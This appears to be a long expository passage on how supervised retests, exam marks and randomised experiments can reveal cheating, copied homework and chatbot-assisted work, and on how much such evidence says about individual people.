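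This is good evidence that the home scores were too high, but much weaker evidence about why. Response times rose by about 3.5 seconds for each point of lower ability, and the flagged candidates' ability estimates fell by about 1.5 points, which accounts for roughly five of the 5.78 seconds. A candidate whose home score was too high because of lucky guesses would also have been slower than expected.

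The company didn't warn candidates about the retest because it decided to hold it only after the home tests had begun. International guidelines recommend a warning, and Aguado and colleagues think the lack of one may help explain the high rate of cheating. They also suggest that some candidates may cheat because many Spanish employers ask for good English that candidates know they won't need at work.

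### Studies that found little cheating

Other researchers have found much less evidence of cheating. Kantrowitz and Dainis (2014), whose results Aguado and colleagues summarise, used the same method with a cognitive test. They flagged 6.4% of candidates with a 5% cutoff and 1.8% with a 1% cutoff. If the cutoffs produced false alarms at their intended rates, more than three quarters of the candidates flagged at the 5% cutoff were honest, as were more than half of those flagged at the 1% cutoff.

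Nye, Do and colleagues (2008) studied 856 applicants from nine European countries who took a test of perceptual speed. They found no evidence of cheating and some evidence of the opposite effect. A helper may be little use on a speed test, since asking for an answer takes time. Nye and colleagues approve unsupervised testing only for tests of this type. Lievens and Burke (2011), in *Dealing with the threats inherent in unproctored Internet testing of cognitive ability*, examined a large testing programme and found negligible drops in score from the unsupervised test to the supervised retest.

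*Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores, Assessment Types* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people by Steger and colleagues (2020). Unsupervised scores were modestly higher, by 0.20 standard deviations on average and by 0.27 when the stakes were high. An average of 0.27 could mean that everyone gained slightly, or that about a quarter of the candidates gained a full standard deviation while the rest gained nothing. A retest could catch many candidates only in the second case.

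The Spanish rate is therefore a poor guide to how common cheating is elsewhere.

### Other reasons for a drop

A drop can also come from regression to the mean. Employers retest people who scored high at home, and some of those scores were high partly because of luck. That luck usually does not repeat on the second test, so the average falls even if everyone is honest.

Regression to the mean is larger when the first test is less precise. Suppose applicants' abilities average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the home test has a standard error of 0.5, honest candidates who score 2 have an average ability of about 1.6, so their scores should fall by about 0.4 on average in the retest. If the standard error is 0.2, the expected fall is about 0.08. The Spanish home test had an error of about 0.2 for strong candidates, so regression to the mean explains very little of the two-point drop among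 those flagged, though it could have pushed a few borderline candidates over the cutoff.

Day-to-day changes in a candidate's performance are a bigger problem. The standard errors in *Z* account for luck with the questions, but not for a bad night's sleep or anxiety in front of a supervisor. Aguado and colleagues simulated honest candidates as having exactly the same ability on both days, which may not be true of real people. If such changes raised the false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 5%, the chance that a flagged candidate had cheated would fall from 83% to 57%.

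The best check is to measure how much scores change when people are supervised both times. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* (Norrøne and Nordmo, 2025) covers 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces who took two sets of supervised tests and one set at home. A few scores differed notably between the home and supervised tests, but similar differences appeared between the two supervised sets. The study found no general inflation of home scores, and unusually high home scores made up less than 1% of the sample. About 5% of candidates reported technical problems or interruptions at home, which would tend to lower their home scores and hide any cheating.

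Where candidates take a test does not seem to matter much by itself. Campion and colleagues compared 902 candidates whom supervisors watched by camera with 891 who came to a test centre. They expected distractions at home to lower the remote candidates' scores on cognitive tests but found no difference. This makes it less likely that leaving home alone explains a large drop in a candidate's score on a supervised retest, although a few candidates could find test centres unnerving without changing the average much.

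Practice usually has the opposite effect. Candidates who have seen one set of questions may do better on the next, which would make a drop in score smaller and cheating harder to detect.

*Z* is useful as evidence of cheating only if ability hardly changes between the two tests. This assumption is more reasonable here than in the seating problem, because a candidate who copies 30 answers about English grammar learns very little English. Most candidates who cheated will therefore still lack the ability a few weeks later.

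### Help from chatbots

Almost all of this research dates from before applicants had chatbots. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) point out in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* that candidates who wanted to cheat on an ability test used to need someone able, willing and available to help. A friend of average ability might not have raised the score. Hickman and colleagues gave two commercial hiring tests to OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored above the 90th percentile on the verbal test but did extremely poorly at completing number series.

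That weakness did not last. Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025) reports that Hickman later tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, on commercial tests for graduate jobs. It did so much better that he concluded that few, if any, unsupervised tests would remain safe.

Applicants' average scores have hardly changed, however. Dabdoub and Pool's *Testing After ChatGPT* compared large samples of applicants who took two cognitive tests and a personality test before or after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were close to zero and went in both directions. This is strong evidence against widespread cheating that raises scores, but it doesn't rule out cheating by a minority. If 5% of applicants each gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations.

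*Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants in 2024 said they had used generative AI, though up to 19% said they had combined it with other resources such as search engines. Reported use was higher among 3,356 applicants in 2025, and a warning about the consequences reduced it. Applicants have a reason to hide AI use, so these figures are probably too low. The warning may have made some applicants less honest about using AI rather than less likely to use it.

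A supervised retest should catch a candidate who lets a chatbot answer every question, because the score will probably fall sharply. In Aguado and colleagues' simulation, the retest caught 85% of candidates of average ability who had raised their home scores by two points. A candidate who asks the chatbot about only a few questions will have a smaller drop and a better chance of going undetected.

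Candidates who would have scored just as high without help are even harder to catch. The simulated cheats all gained at least half a point, so the published detection rates do not cover an able candidate who copied every answer to save effort. Such cases may be common. Podium's *many cheat few succeed*, a test vendor's summary of its own research, reports that about one unsupervised candidate in five shows signs of trying to cheat, but only about one in twenty gains a meaningful advantage. If that is right, around three quarters of those who try would show little or no drop on a retest.

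An employer who doubts a score can give a full supervised test and use that result, without deciding whether the candidate cheated. Aguado and colleagues warn that *Z* alone may not be strong enough evidence to reject someone. In their procedure, a flagged candidate's supervised score replaced the home score.

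## Copied homework and closed-book examinations

Employers who retest a job candidate seldom know how the candidate arrived at the answers on the first test, so they can't check whether their suspicions are right. Teachers who set homework online have more evidence, because the software records when a student opened each problem, which answers they tried and when they finished. Researchers can use these records to estimate who copied, then compare the estimate with marks from a supervised exam.

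In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010) did this with introductory physics classes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students did their homework in Mastering Physics, an online tutor that offers hints and comments on wrong answers.

### Detecting copying from response times

The method came from an earlier study by the same research group, *Time to Completion of Web-Based Physics Problems with Tutoring* (Warnakulasooriya, Palazzo and Pritchard, 2007). The study timed about 400 students on 12 problems and found three groups. About 65% worked through a problem with the tutor's help, typically in 17 minutes. Another 25% left the problem and typically finished it about a day after opening it. The remaining 10% took about 1.4 minutes, and most of them made no mistakes.

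Warnakulasooriya and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these quick students were just good at physics. First, reading the question and typing the answer takes more than 2.5 minutes for most of the problems. Second, when coauthor David Pritchard, an MIT physics professor, raced through five problems, he made frequent mistakes and still averaged 7.6 minutes on each, compared with 1.6 for the quick students. Third, students who answered more than half of their problems this quickly scored 1.3 standard deviations below the class average on the final exam.

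The third reason uses low exam marks to help show that the quick answers were copied, so those marks are not fully independent evidence that copiers do badly in exams. But the first two reasons are strong enough without it. Science News' *Homework makes the grade* adds that the tutor showed one problem at a time, so students couldn't work out a whole assignment in advance and then type in all the answers.

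Response times are less useful where students can see the problems early. *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013) covers physics courses at the US Air Force Academy in which students used the same tutor but could do much of the work before opening a problem. Among the weaker students, time per problem had no visible relationship with exam scores.

The method also misses anyone who copies an answer and waits ten minutes before typing it in. Even so, students in an anonymous survey reported about a third less copying than Palazzo and colleagues had detected.

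### Copiers' exam results

At first, students copied about 11% of their online problems. *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives the distribution for autumn 2003. Of the students, 51% copied less than 10% of their problems, 29% copied between 10% and 30%, 10% copied between 30% and 50%, and 10% copied more than half. Palazzo and colleagues call everyone above 30% a repetitive copier.

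Copiers and other students were about equally good at physics and maths on the first day of class. By the final exam, the students who copied more than half their homework were 1.3 standard deviations behind those who copied less than 10%. If marks in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average heavy copier did worse than about 90% of the students who rarely copied.

Palazzo and colleagues report a larger fall, of two standard deviations over the term, on exam problems like the copied ones. According to The Tech, the researchers got this figure by extending the trend to a hypothetical student who copied every problem. The heavy copiers copied 62% of their problems on average.

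Repetitive copiers were also about three times as likely as other students to fail the course. They were four times as likely not to finish the required two terms of physics on time, according to *Detection, patterns, consequences, and remediation of electronic homework copying* (Palazzo, 2006).

About 20% of the 2003 class were repetitive copiers, and they were about three times as likely to fail as other students. A student who failed therefore had about a 43% chance of being a repetitive copier, so most of the students who failed were probably not repetitive copiers. Passing is even weaker evidence. If 15% of repetitive copiers and 5% of the others fail, a student who passes still has an 18% chance of being a repetitive copier, barely below the initial 20%.

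### Algebra and concepts

Copying homework problems that needed an algebraic answer was associated with a steep decline in performance on similar exam problems. But it was not significantly associated with how much students' conceptual understanding improved between tests at the start and end of the course. An algebraic problem might ask for a formula for the acceleration of a block on a slope, and a conceptual one might ask whether a heavier block would slide down faster.

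An exam with only conceptual questions would have shown no sign of copying, perhaps because the copiers had learned the concepts in the lectures and classes they attended with everyone else. The exam could reveal copying only by testing the skill the homework was supposed to build, and only because the copiers hadn't acquired that skill some other way.

In MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, also argues that the difference strongly implies that copying caused the copiers' decline in algebraic problems, since they did learn the physics for which they hadn't copied the homework. This is a good argument against the idea that copiers were simply weak students or had given up on physics, but it is less convincing against the idea that they practiced too little in general. Solving algebraic problems may take hours of practice that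 understanding the concepts does not. If so, students who do little work will fall behind mainly in algebra, whether they copy the homework or leave it blank.

### Effort and time

Two nights before the weekly deadline, students who copied little or nothing had done about half of the assignment, while repetitive copiers had done about 15%, MIT News reports. Palazzo and colleagues call a late start "by far the strongest correlate of copying" in a passage quoted by *MIT Physics Students, and Copying Homework* (2010), a teacher's blog post. Men copied more than women, and students who mainly wanted a grade copied more than those who mainly wanted to learn. The first-day test shows that the groups began with similar ability, but not that they were equally willing to work.

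Poor performance may also have caused some of the copying. Copying was three times as common after the midterm exams as in the first three weeks, perhaps because students who had done badly in a midterm or fallen behind started to copy.

A teacher who wants to know whether copying harms learning has to separate the effect of copying from these other differences. This matters less to someone who only wants to infer from exam marks who copied. If laziness leads to both copying and low marks, low marks are still evidence of copying. But a student who does every problem alone and never revises may get the same low mark, and in a class with many such students the likelihood ratio would be smaller than at MIT.

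Later changes to the courses don't settle the question of cause either. MIT replaced lectures in the mechanics course with smaller classes with more staff contact. In the electricity course, it made copying harder in the online tutor and replaced pass-or-nothing grading with letter grades. Copying fell from about 11% of problems to less than 3%, and fewer students failed. Some students may have passed because they stopped copying, and others because the teaching was better. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning help at random.

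### Homework before chatbots

Before chatbots, homework was a fairly good guide to exam performance. *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014) used a statistical model to estimate students' ability from their online homework. These estimates had correlations of between 0.60 and 0.72 with exam data, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

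*A New Item Response Theory Model for Open-Ended Online Homework* (2015) treats a student's tendency to copy as a separate trait from ability. Separating the two made homework a better predictor of exam performance. The model estimated that students copied about 12% of their first attempts on average, close to the 11% at MIT, and that a few copied half.

A weak relationship between homework and exams can have causes other than copying. At the Air Force Academy, less able students who completed more of their homework did worse in exams. The researchers suspected that some of them had copied, but the result remained when students with high completion rates were removed from the analysis. Homework that is too hard for a student may take up time they could have spent on something more useful.

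The relationship between homework and exam performance weakened in some courses well before ChatGPT. An eleven-year study of 2,433 students in 12 college lecture courses compared each student's answers to homework questions with their answers to exam questions about the same facts or principles. Some students did better on the homework than on the related exam questions. The share of students who didn't benefit from answering homework questions correctly rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017.

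Forgetting could explain why some students do worse in the exam, but probably not why the share almost quadrupled. In the last two years, the researchers also asked students how they did their homework. Homework benefited those who said they worked out their own answers, but not those who said they copied from another source. But the 55% is not an estimate of how many students copied, because the researchers counted students by their results, not by how they had worked.

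### Homework since chatbots

*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) studies a programming course at Purdue University in Indiana. Students write their code on the university's server, which saves a copy every time they test it. The researchers' software, also called Argus, searches these copies for signs of chatbot use, such as techniques that the course hasn't taught, comments that mention a chatbot by name, or 30 or more new lines appearing at a rate of at least 15 a minute. It combines the signs into a score for each student. The researchers compared these scores with marks in supervised, closed-book exams, and also ran the software on homework from earlier years.

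| Spring term | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In 2020, students with more of these signs did slightly better in the exam. Racovan and colleagues note that experienced programmers can produce the same signs, which may explain this result. By 2026, students with more of the signs did much worse, presumably because most of them had used a chatbot. The same record of how someone worked can therefore be evidence of something different once a new kind of help becomes available.

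In 2026, staff also reviewed the records by hand and flagged 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm, or 45.7%. Flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with a single flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, while those with eight or more averaged 54.4%. Half of the flagged students averaged above 65.9%, so it would be hard to identify flagged students by their exam marks alone.

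The correlation was also weaker for the final exam (−0.31), which required less coding, than for the two midterms (both about −0.52). This resembles the difference between algebraic and conceptual problems at MIT. Unlike the MIT group, Racovan and colleagues do not compare students' ability before the course, so the correlation may exist because weaker programmers were more likely to use a chatbot.

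*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reduces this difficulty by comparing maths word problems with graph problems on ALEKS, an online learning platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem requires them to read and adjust a figure on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school, 9.0% in middle school and not detectable in grade 5, where children are least likely to use a chatbot by themselves. A general decline in students' effort should have affected both kinds of problem.

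The researchers then looked at a college placement test on the same platform. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would reduce a 70% chance to about 64%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, so anyone who looked only at those would have concluded that students were getting better at word problems.

The supervised result is fairly imprecise, with a plausible range from a 2% to a 44% fall. The study times and test answers also come from separate datasets, so the study can show that students in general hurried more and remembered less, but not that the students who hurried were the ones who forgot.

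The type of course may also matter. Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, compared homework with supervised exams in three courses at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework partly predicted exam marks in courses based on routine procedures, but hardly at all in more advanced ones. Requiring handwritten solutions made little difference, perhaps because students can copy a chatbot's solution by hand. The advanced classes had only 25 to 30 students, so the correlations can easily be 0.3 too high or too low by chance.

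Kortemeyer and Bauer (2023), in *Cheat sites and artificial intelligence usage in online introductory physics courses*, found no such effect among 221 students at Michigan State University. The students averaged 83% in unsupervised online quizzes and 54% in supervised ones. On five problems that reappeared in the supervised final with new numbers, their average fell from 90% to 51%. But students who reported using more AI or other internet help did not do significantly worse under supervision. When all the marks and survey answers were used together to predict final exam results, only the supervised quiz marks were a significant predictor.

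This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. Students reported their own use, some of it against the rules, and may have underreported it, as the MIT students did with their copying. The prediction also includes marks from the supervised quizzes, which would already be lower if copying homework had left students less able to solve physics problems. Their survey answers would then add little to the prediction. The study also dates from autumn 2023, when students reported using AI for only 17% of their homework problems and other internet resources for half.

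Grades based partly on homework have become less reliable. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* reports Igor Chirikov's analysis of marks for more than 500,000 students at a Texas university. In the courses most exposed to AI, the share of A grades has risen by 13 percentage points since 2022. The increase came from homework grades, not exam scores, according to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*.

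### Open and closed books

Unlike a closed-book exam, an open-book exam tests how well students can find, judge and use information. A student who copied the seating problem can look up the formula for round tables in the exam, but still has to recognise that it applies. Passing an open-book exam is weaker evidence that the student did the homework than passing a closed-book one, because the book can supply a method the student never learned.

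Performance on an exam can depend on what students know even when the exam allows AI. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, a study of a graduate course at the Georgia Institute of Technology, found that the value of AI depended partly on how well prepared students were.

Many teachers choose take-home exams to test skills such as analysis and evaluation. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a 2019 review by Bengtsson in which unauthorised help was the most frequently mentioned disadvantage of take-home exams. Bengtsson found few direct comparisons with other exams, so nobody has a good estimate of how much higher students score at home without cheating.

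An exam can be closed-book without being supervised. In March 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave a closed-book midterm at Brown University that students took at home. They had eleven hours for a two-hour exam and promised not to use their notes or any other help. The 86 students averaged 96%. Serrano then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or missed the exam. The 59 who took it had averaged 95.7% on the midterm and averaged 48.8% on the final.

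Topaz and Bahl were more interested in the correlation between marks on the two exams than in the fall in the average. A harder final or a more stressful exam room would lower most students' marks but leave the best students near the top. In simulated classes where everyone worked honestly, the correlation was usually between 0.4 and 0.7, even allowing for the many students at or near full marks on the midterm. The real correlation was 0.06, so midterm marks were almost useless for predicting marks on the final.

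Outside help on the midterm could explain this, but so could a final that tested very different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that no one can tell from the marks which explanation is right, let alone who cheated. The midterm papers contain more direct evidence. Many students proved one result by the same roundabout argument, although the standard proof was short, and ChatGPT produced that argument too when Serrano gave it the questions.

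A fairly high correlation between unsupervised and supervised marks doesn't show that students worked honestly either. Topaz and Bahl describe a study by Chan and Ahn of about 2,000 students whose exams moved online during the pandemic. The students' unsupervised and supervised marks correlated at 0.59, which Chan and Ahn took as a sign that cheating was either rare or ineffective. Newton, a critic, pointed out that the unsupervised marks were also 0.4 standard deviations higher. If everyone gains about the same from cheating, marks rise but the students' order stays the same.

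### How universities have responded

Some universities are moving more of their assessment into supervised rooms. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton scheduled 49 take-home finals in spring 2026, down from 168 a year earlier. *Stepping back from a digital age* discusses paper-and-pen coding exams in first-year engineering at Texas A&M University. Students there had previously taken exams on computers, and staff noticed more cheating after tools like ChatGPT arrived, even though most of these computer exams took place in a supervised room.

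Other courses keep homework but count it less toward the grade. MIT's *Grading Policies* for a spring 2026 circuits course make quizzes and the final exam the main means of assessment. Everything else is intended primarily for learning.

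## Experiments that assign who does the work

Students at MIT and Purdue decided for themselves whether to copy or use a chatbot, so their exam marks partly reflect what kind of student makes that choice. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who may use help during practice, then test everyone without it. Apart from chance differences, the groups start out equal, so a later difference is an effect of the help. The researchers also know who had help, so they can measure the two pass rates that a teacher with only Friday's results has to guess.

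The researchers assign only access to help, though, and people use that access differently. Some ask a chatbot for the answer, some ask it to explain an idea, and some ignore it.

### A chatbot in mathematics classes

Teachers' worries about copied homework helped prompt the best-known of these experiments, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. One group practised with a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used a tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints but not the full solution. A control group had only books and notes.

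During practice, the students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the controls, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without help. The plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the controls, and the tutor group scored about the same as the controls.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail. About 50 classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they immediately took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem was a held-out variant of a practice problem and conceptually very similar to it. Practice and exam both counted towards grades, so students had a reason to try on both.

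The percentages are changes relative to low marks. The control group averaged 28% on the practice problems and 32% on the exam, and the plain chatbot lowered the exam average by 5.4 percentage points. Individual marks had a standard deviation of 27.7 points, so the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Bastani and colleagues found stronger evidence that the lower marks came from students copying without thinking than from the chatbot misleading them. The message students sent most often was a request for the answer. Students also know arithmetic fairly well and should have caught the chatbot's arithmetic errors, yet those errors hurt their practice marks about as much as its errors of logic did. The chatbot could have misled students, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked for one, but its errors of logic lowered marks only on the practice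 problems and had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems.

The tutor group is harder for an examiner to judge. These students earned more than twice as many practice marks as the controls, so some of the work must have come from the hints. They also did some of it themselves, and over the four sessions they increasingly offered their own attempts and asked for specific help. On the exam they scored 0.4 points below the controls, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so an examiner could not have told from the marks who had practised with the tutor and who with a textbook.

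### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a much larger difference among 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. The developers then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

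The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores) of 0.738. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the developers without AI how the library works.

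In a first pilot study, 35% of the control group used AI despite being told not to. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and some participants used it on the quiz too. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without such recordings, some people in an "unaided" group will have had help, which will usually make the measured difference between the groups too small.

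The recordings also let the researchers see how people worked. They sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns:

| How the developer used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
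| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

Shen and Tamkin say the last three patterns preserved learning. Developers wrote the code themselves in only one of the three. The two people with the highest average quiz score let the AI produce the code and then asked it questions until they understood. They relied on the AI to complete the task as much as the four who delegated everything did, but an examiner who saw only the quiz scores would have thought these two had worked alone.

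Two people are too few to show that this is a good way to learn. Participants also chose their own approach, so the strongest programmers may have chosen the approaches that look best. But the two are real examples of how someone can copy first and understand later. The study also found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who pasted the AI's code and people who typed it out by hand.

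### How often the test would be right

A large difference between averages can still be a poor guide to individuals. Shen and Tamkin do not calculate how well their quiz would identify who had AI, but this follows from *d* if the scores in both groups form bell curves with the same spread. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Then:

*chance that a random person who worked alone outscores a random person with AI = Φ(d / √2)*

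*share of people whom a cutoff halfway between the averages classifies correctly = Φ(d / 2)*

With a *d* of 0.738, someone who worked alone would outscore someone who used AI about 70% of the time. About 64% of those who worked alone would score above the midpoint between the two groups' averages, as would about 36% of those who used AI. Guessing that people above the midpoint worked alone and people below it used AI would therefore be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

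The likelihood ratio for a score above the cutoff is 64/36, or about 1.8. If one person in ten had used AI, a low score would raise the probability that a given person had used it from 10% to 17%, which is far too low to justify an accusation.

These figures are uncertain. With 52 participants, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3, which would put the likelihood ratio between about 1.2 and 2.9. To classify 90% of people correctly, the groups would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart. Even the gap of 1.3 standard deviations between MIT's heaviest copiers and the students who rarely copied would let us classify only 74% correctly.

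### Taking the chatbot away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with adults in the United States. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. The researchers then removed the sidebar and gave participants three more problems. Participants who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, and controls who had worked alone solved 74% (*d* = 0.45). In a second experiment with fractions, the figures were 71% and 77% (*d* = 0.20), and in a third, with reading comprehension, they were 76% and 89% (*d* = 0.42).

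The two fraction experiments screened participants differently. In the first, the researchers wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this screening by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short pretest taken without help. They excluded about 12% of each group, and the gap between the groups on the final problems was less than half as large as in the first experiment.

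The first screening was a flaw for Liu and colleagues because they wanted to isolate the effect of AI. A teacher who looks into correct homework is in much the same position as the researchers were in that first experiment, because the teacher sees only the students who succeeded, and help allows weaker students to succeed. The later test may therefore separate students who had help from those who didn't better than a perfectly balanced experiment would suggest. But it does so partly by detecting who was already weak, and a strong student who copied will still look like one who didn't.

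The same reasoning applies to the Turkish students. The controls earned only 28% of the practice marks, so those who got a particular problem right without help were probably better than average at mathematics.

Some of the difference in these experiments also came from people giving up. Participants could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. In the first experiment, people who had lost the chatbot skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for controls. In the reading experiment, the rates were 8% and 1%. The second experiment found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. If people would have solved all the extra problems they skipped had they tried, skipping would account for about half of the gap in correct answers. Someone who saw only the number of correct answers could therefore mistake less willingness to keep trying for a loss of skill.

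As in the programming study, results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the controls' 77%, and those who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but it consisted of three simple fraction problems, and people who ignore a chatbot may be more determined in ways that such a test doesn't measure.

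### When people with AI score higher

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. In supervised computer labs at Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers chose at random which labs could use AI. Everyone then took a short test, and about a week later returned for a longer test and a second essay, all without help.

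The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Scores on the second test were less spread out, so both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI labs were more likely to break the rules during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the first gain.

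Someone who took a high score a week later as a sign of unaided work would have been wrong more often than right. The table applies the earlier formulas to all four studies. None of the papers reports these conversions, and they are rough for the study by Liu and colleagues because its final tests had only three problems. A negative number in the second column means people with AI did better.

| Experiment | Advantage of working alone, in standard deviations | Chance that a person who worked alone scores higher | Share a halfway cutoff classifies correctly | Likelihood ratio for a high score |
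|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 0.74 | 70% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, first fractions experiment | 0.45 | 62% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 0.42 | 62% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 0.20 | 56% | 54% | 1.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | 0.19 | 55% | 54% | 1.2 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
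| Contractor and Reyes, one week later | −0.27 | 42% | 45% | 0.8 |

A teacher who knew more about each student could do slightly better. In the Turkish experiment, earlier grades and the other factors in the researchers' model explain about 39% of the variation in exam marks. Adjusting for these factors would raise the cutoff's accuracy for the plain chatbot from 54% to about 55%.

The result at Middlebury probably differed mainly because of the task. The Turkish students practised the same kind of problem that was on the exam, so those who copied answers missed the practice they needed. The Middlebury students wrote an essay but were tested on facts and concepts. If a chatbot drafted a paragraph for them, they did less writing, which the test didn't measure, and had more time to learn the material. Students with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing (about 48%, compared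 with 53% for the others) and a larger share reading and searching (about 49%, compared with 45%). They also used the chatbot more often to explain concepts than to draft text.

The laboratory setting also helped, because students had little else to do for 35 minutes, so those with AI spent about as long on the work as those without. Contractor and Reyes warn that students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to finish sooner, and so could learn less overall even if they learn more per minute.

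About a third of the students who used the chatbot had it do the work for them. An AI detector flagged 54% of the text in their first essays. Graders rated those essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the controls' essays, but a week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the advantage was 0.02. On the knowledge test after a week, these students scored 0.19 standard deviations above the controls, a difference small enough to be chance. Neither unaided result fell below the controls', but the change between their first and second essays set these students apart. An examiner who compares the aided work with the unaided work, as employers do when they retest applicants, is more likely to notice such students than one who looks only at the later score.

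These students also chose how to use the AI, so their comparison with the controls is not randomised. Higher-scoring students gained more from access than the weakest did, and nearly all the Middlebury students were strong by national standards. A class with more struggling students might show a smaller gain.

Contractor and Reyes compared their result from one college with 13 other randomised experiments in which students learned with or without AI and then took an unaided test. On average, AI raised later scores by 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the student, and gains from those in which it acted as a coach. In a German experiment with 275 programming students, two kinds of chatbot improved the work students did with AI, but neither noticeably changed what the students knew afterwards.

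An examiner therefore can't apply a likelihood ratio from one study to another. The ratio depends on what help people had, how they used it, and whether the test measures the part of the work that the help replaced. In some settings the ratio is below one, which means that good unaided performance later is evidence against a person having done their own thinking.

### Performance and learning

In a 2015 review, Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguished performance, what people can do during or just after practice, from learning, a lasting change that lets them remember or use something later. Performance can improve a lot while learning barely changes, as happened with the Turkish students who used the tutor. Learning can also improve while performance gets worse. For example, students who mix several types of problem in one practice session usually make more mistakes than students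 who do one type at a time, but often remember more a week later.

People tend to judge how much they have learned by how well practice went. The Turkish students who used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Those who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it. Asking students whether they learned from their homework is a poor substitute for testing them.

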